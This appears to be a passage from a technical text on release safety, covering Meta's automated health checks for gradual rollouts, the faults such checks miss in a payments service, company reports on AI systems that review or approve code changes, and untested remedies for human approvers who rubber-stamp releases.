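Changes that deploy automatically still need a health check, an automatic test of production measurements that decides whether a rollout continues. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that every code and configuration change at Meta has to pass.

A rollout usually begins in a test environment that receives copies of real requests. The new version then goes to a few production servers, then to more, with a waiting period after each step. During the wait, the system compares the servers that have the new version with similar ones that don't.

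Each check has three parts. A query fetches a measurement, such as the share of requests that fail, and the system fills in which servers belong to each group. Thresholds turn the measurement into a pass or a fail. A third setting lists the stages at which the check applies. For the payments service, a first stage might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Measurement | New version, 1 server | Old version, 49 servers | Rule | Verdict |
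|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use | 62% | 60% | Below 90% | Pass |
| Memory use | 71% | 64% | Below 90% | Pass |
| Failed requests | 0.9% | 0.5% | Below 1% | Pass |
| Failed requests | 0.9% | 0.5% | At most 1.2 times the old version | Fail |

The fixed limit on failed requests misses the fault because a 0.9% failure rate would be acceptable on a bad day. Comparing the two groups catches it because both run under the same conditions, which also avoids false alarms during busy evenings and traffic spikes. A service on a single server has no second group, so the system compares the server with its own earlier measurements.

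When a check fails, most of Meta's production pipelines roll back to the old version, and some pause and call an engineer. The service's owner gets a message with the failing check, the measurement and a link to the details. A check can tolerate a certain share of bad readings, and its owner decides what happens when the data is missing.

Checks on very small groups are unreliable. If one server handles 2,000 requests during the wait and 0.5% normally fail, about 10 should fail, give or take 3. A fault that raised failures by a fifth would produce 12, which nobody could tell from chance. With 200,000 requests, the same fault would produce 1,200 failures instead of 1,000, and chance would account for only about 30 either way. Owners can therefore skip a check at the earliest stages, but a subtle fault then reaches more customers before anyone notices.

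Meta measures each check's precision, the share of its failures that pointed to a real problem, and its recall, the share of real problems that it caught. A daily program combines the check's verdicts with what happened next, such as whether an engineer dismissed the alarm or the team deployed the same change again after a rollback. Before changing a check, its owner can replay the new version against 30 days of past measurements to see which incidents it would have flagged and which false alarms it would have raised.

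Over one year this work reduced false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers examined 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was only about half a percentage point too low. But a team can also reduce false alarms by loosening every threshold, and KL and colleagues give no company-wide recall figure that would rule this out. Teams had a reason to loosen thresholds, since engineers stopped investigating checks that often failed for no reason, much as approval fatigue leads people to ignore warnings.

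### Faults that health checks miss

Some faults appear only after hours of traffic, when the rollout may already have finished. Others damage a different service from the one that changed. Meta now works out which services depend on each other and runs their checks too.

KL and colleagues don't discuss data corruption or security holes, and comparing servers is a poor way to find either. If #831 retried card payments that had already succeeded, some customers would pay twice, but the number of failed payments would fall and the new version would look healthier than the old one. The original refund bug, which left customers a cent short, also produced successful requests. If #809 accidentally wrote card numbers into the logs, no ordinary measurement would change.

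The team can add checks for faults it can imagine, such as the number of charges per order or a daily comparison of refunds with the bank's records. Neither these checks nor the sorting rules would have sent #809 to a person. A scanner that looks for card numbers in logs would be more reliable here than a health check or a tired approver.

Gradual rollout can't protect the database either. The payments service has many servers but one database, so the team can't try a change on 2% of the database and wait. When #815 runs, every server loses the payment records at once. The sorting table therefore sends changes to stored data to a person even when the health checks are excellent.

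### AI systems that review releases

Several companies now let AI systems approve code without a human reviewer, but nearly all of these systems review single changes before the merge, not whole releases. Amazon's DevOps Agent comes closest to advising a release approver. AWS (2026) began previewing the agent's release-readiness reviews in June 2026. According to AWS's *Release management*, the agent checks changes for policy breaches, unsafe access settings, and effects on other repositories. It can also write tests and run them against a running copy of the application. Its report recommends "BLOCK", "Proceed with Caution" or "Safe to Release". For a high-risk change, it can suggest a feature flag, but the developer decides whether to use one. The manual gives no figures for how often the recommendations are right.

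The system that Adams and colleagues describe goes further by both approving and merging changes. For agent-written changes, it first excludes sensitive areas, including code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and then requires a low risk score. A language model then reads the code and must classify every edit as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The agent's instruction set must also have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. After approval, there is a delay during which a person can still object.

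By the time of the study, the system had merged over 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and teams reverted them a third as often. But the system picked the safest changes to begin with. In the 2024 study, the safer half of Meta's changes accounted for only 15.4% of severe incidents, so choosing that half, without any AI review, would have given a severe-incident rate less than a fifth of the other half's. The other filters probably explain much of the remaining gap. The results are good evidence that Meta can identify harmless changes, but little evidence about whether the language model catches harmful ones.

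Vercel ran a smaller and clearer test. A language model labelled each pull request as high or low risk, and an agent approved the low-risk ones. The team reverted none of the 671 that skipped human review and two of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed anyway. The difference could be due to chance or to which changes engineers chose to have reviewed. The one rollback tied to an incident came from a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had reviewed and approved.

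Intercom reports that AI systems approved over 19% of its pull requests. In the first four weeks of wider use, AI systems both wrote and reviewed 497 changes that went to production. Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. The revert rates compare authors, not reviewers, and people may keep the harder work for themselves.

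None of these companies measured how often the reviewing system shares a mistake with the system that wrote the code. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 70% of ordinary faults but none that come from a false belief it shares with the author, and one fault in ten is of the second kind. Out of 100 faults, it misses 27 of the 90 ordinary ones and all 10 shared ones. The shared faults are 10% of all faults but 27% of those that get past review. A low overall revert rate could easily hide them, particularly if they do damage slowly.

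In the payments release, an AI reviewer that relied on the false assumption behind #815 could mark the release safe. The team can let the reviewer add caution but not remove it, as with the ranking on the approval page. The reviewer could send #809 to a person if it detected the card numbers, but it couldn't clear #815, because that verdict comes from the infrastructure plan.

A company also has to control changes to the AI reviewer. At the software company Ona, according to Stark, the head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the reviewer's criteria or prompt, and replacing the model counts as a material change. This is sensible because a new model may miss different faults, so the old model's record is weak evidence of how well the new one will work.

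### Remedies for the human step

Sorting releases leaves fewer for a person to approve, but she can still rubber-stamp them. Most proposed remedies for this have had little or no testing.

For merge review, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing anyone with a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside later defects. They didn't test these ideas. Rotation fits their finding that approval rates rose as each reviewer gained experience. But it would have people who know the payments service less well approving its releases, and bad releases would be just as rare whoever reviews them.

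A long run of approvals is only weak evidence that an approver isn't really reviewing releases. If 5% of releases are bad, even a perfect approver has a 36% chance of approving 20 in a row. An audit should therefore give a second engineer the saved approval pages for a few releases from the run and check whether that engineer would have decided differently. Bodkin and colleagues propose penalties for failing their own audits, in which developers explain what their agents built. A team that failed repeatedly, or failed on a critical system, would lose its authority to release, and the affected releases would be removed from production.

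Requiring approvers to write a reason helps auditors, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes approvers review more carefully. A specific question, such as "Which change here would be hardest to undo?", would probably work better than an empty text box because approvers can't answer it with just "ok".

The evidence on sending people fewer requests is mixed. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, but the share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped barely moved, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, although the agent also posted a warning on each high-risk change, which may have prompted some of those concerns. A lighter load may help people who were already reading the changes and do little for those who weren't. A team at Google Cloud, whose developers had started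 approving agents' requests by reflex, set quiet hours to stop requests arriving in the evening or at weekends. This protects developers' rest but doesn't give them more information for judging the requests the next morning.

Smaller requests have plausible benefits, but they haven't been tested directly at a release gate. Intercom's AI reviewer refuses large pull requests, which pushes authors to split them. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that the software company Assembled merged 3.5 times as many large changes after it let an AI system approve low-risk ones. The system generally didn't approve the large changes. People may have had more time to review them, or may have approved them faster with less care. Wang's figures count merges, so they can't distinguish the two.

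A company could test any of these remedies with the planted faults described earlier, by introducing the remedy in half its teams and comparing how many faults each half catches. The company would need about 93 drills in each half to detect an improvement in the catch rate from 30% to 50% with the usual statistical confidence. A bank or a large technology company could run that many in a year, but the payments team would have to rely on their results.
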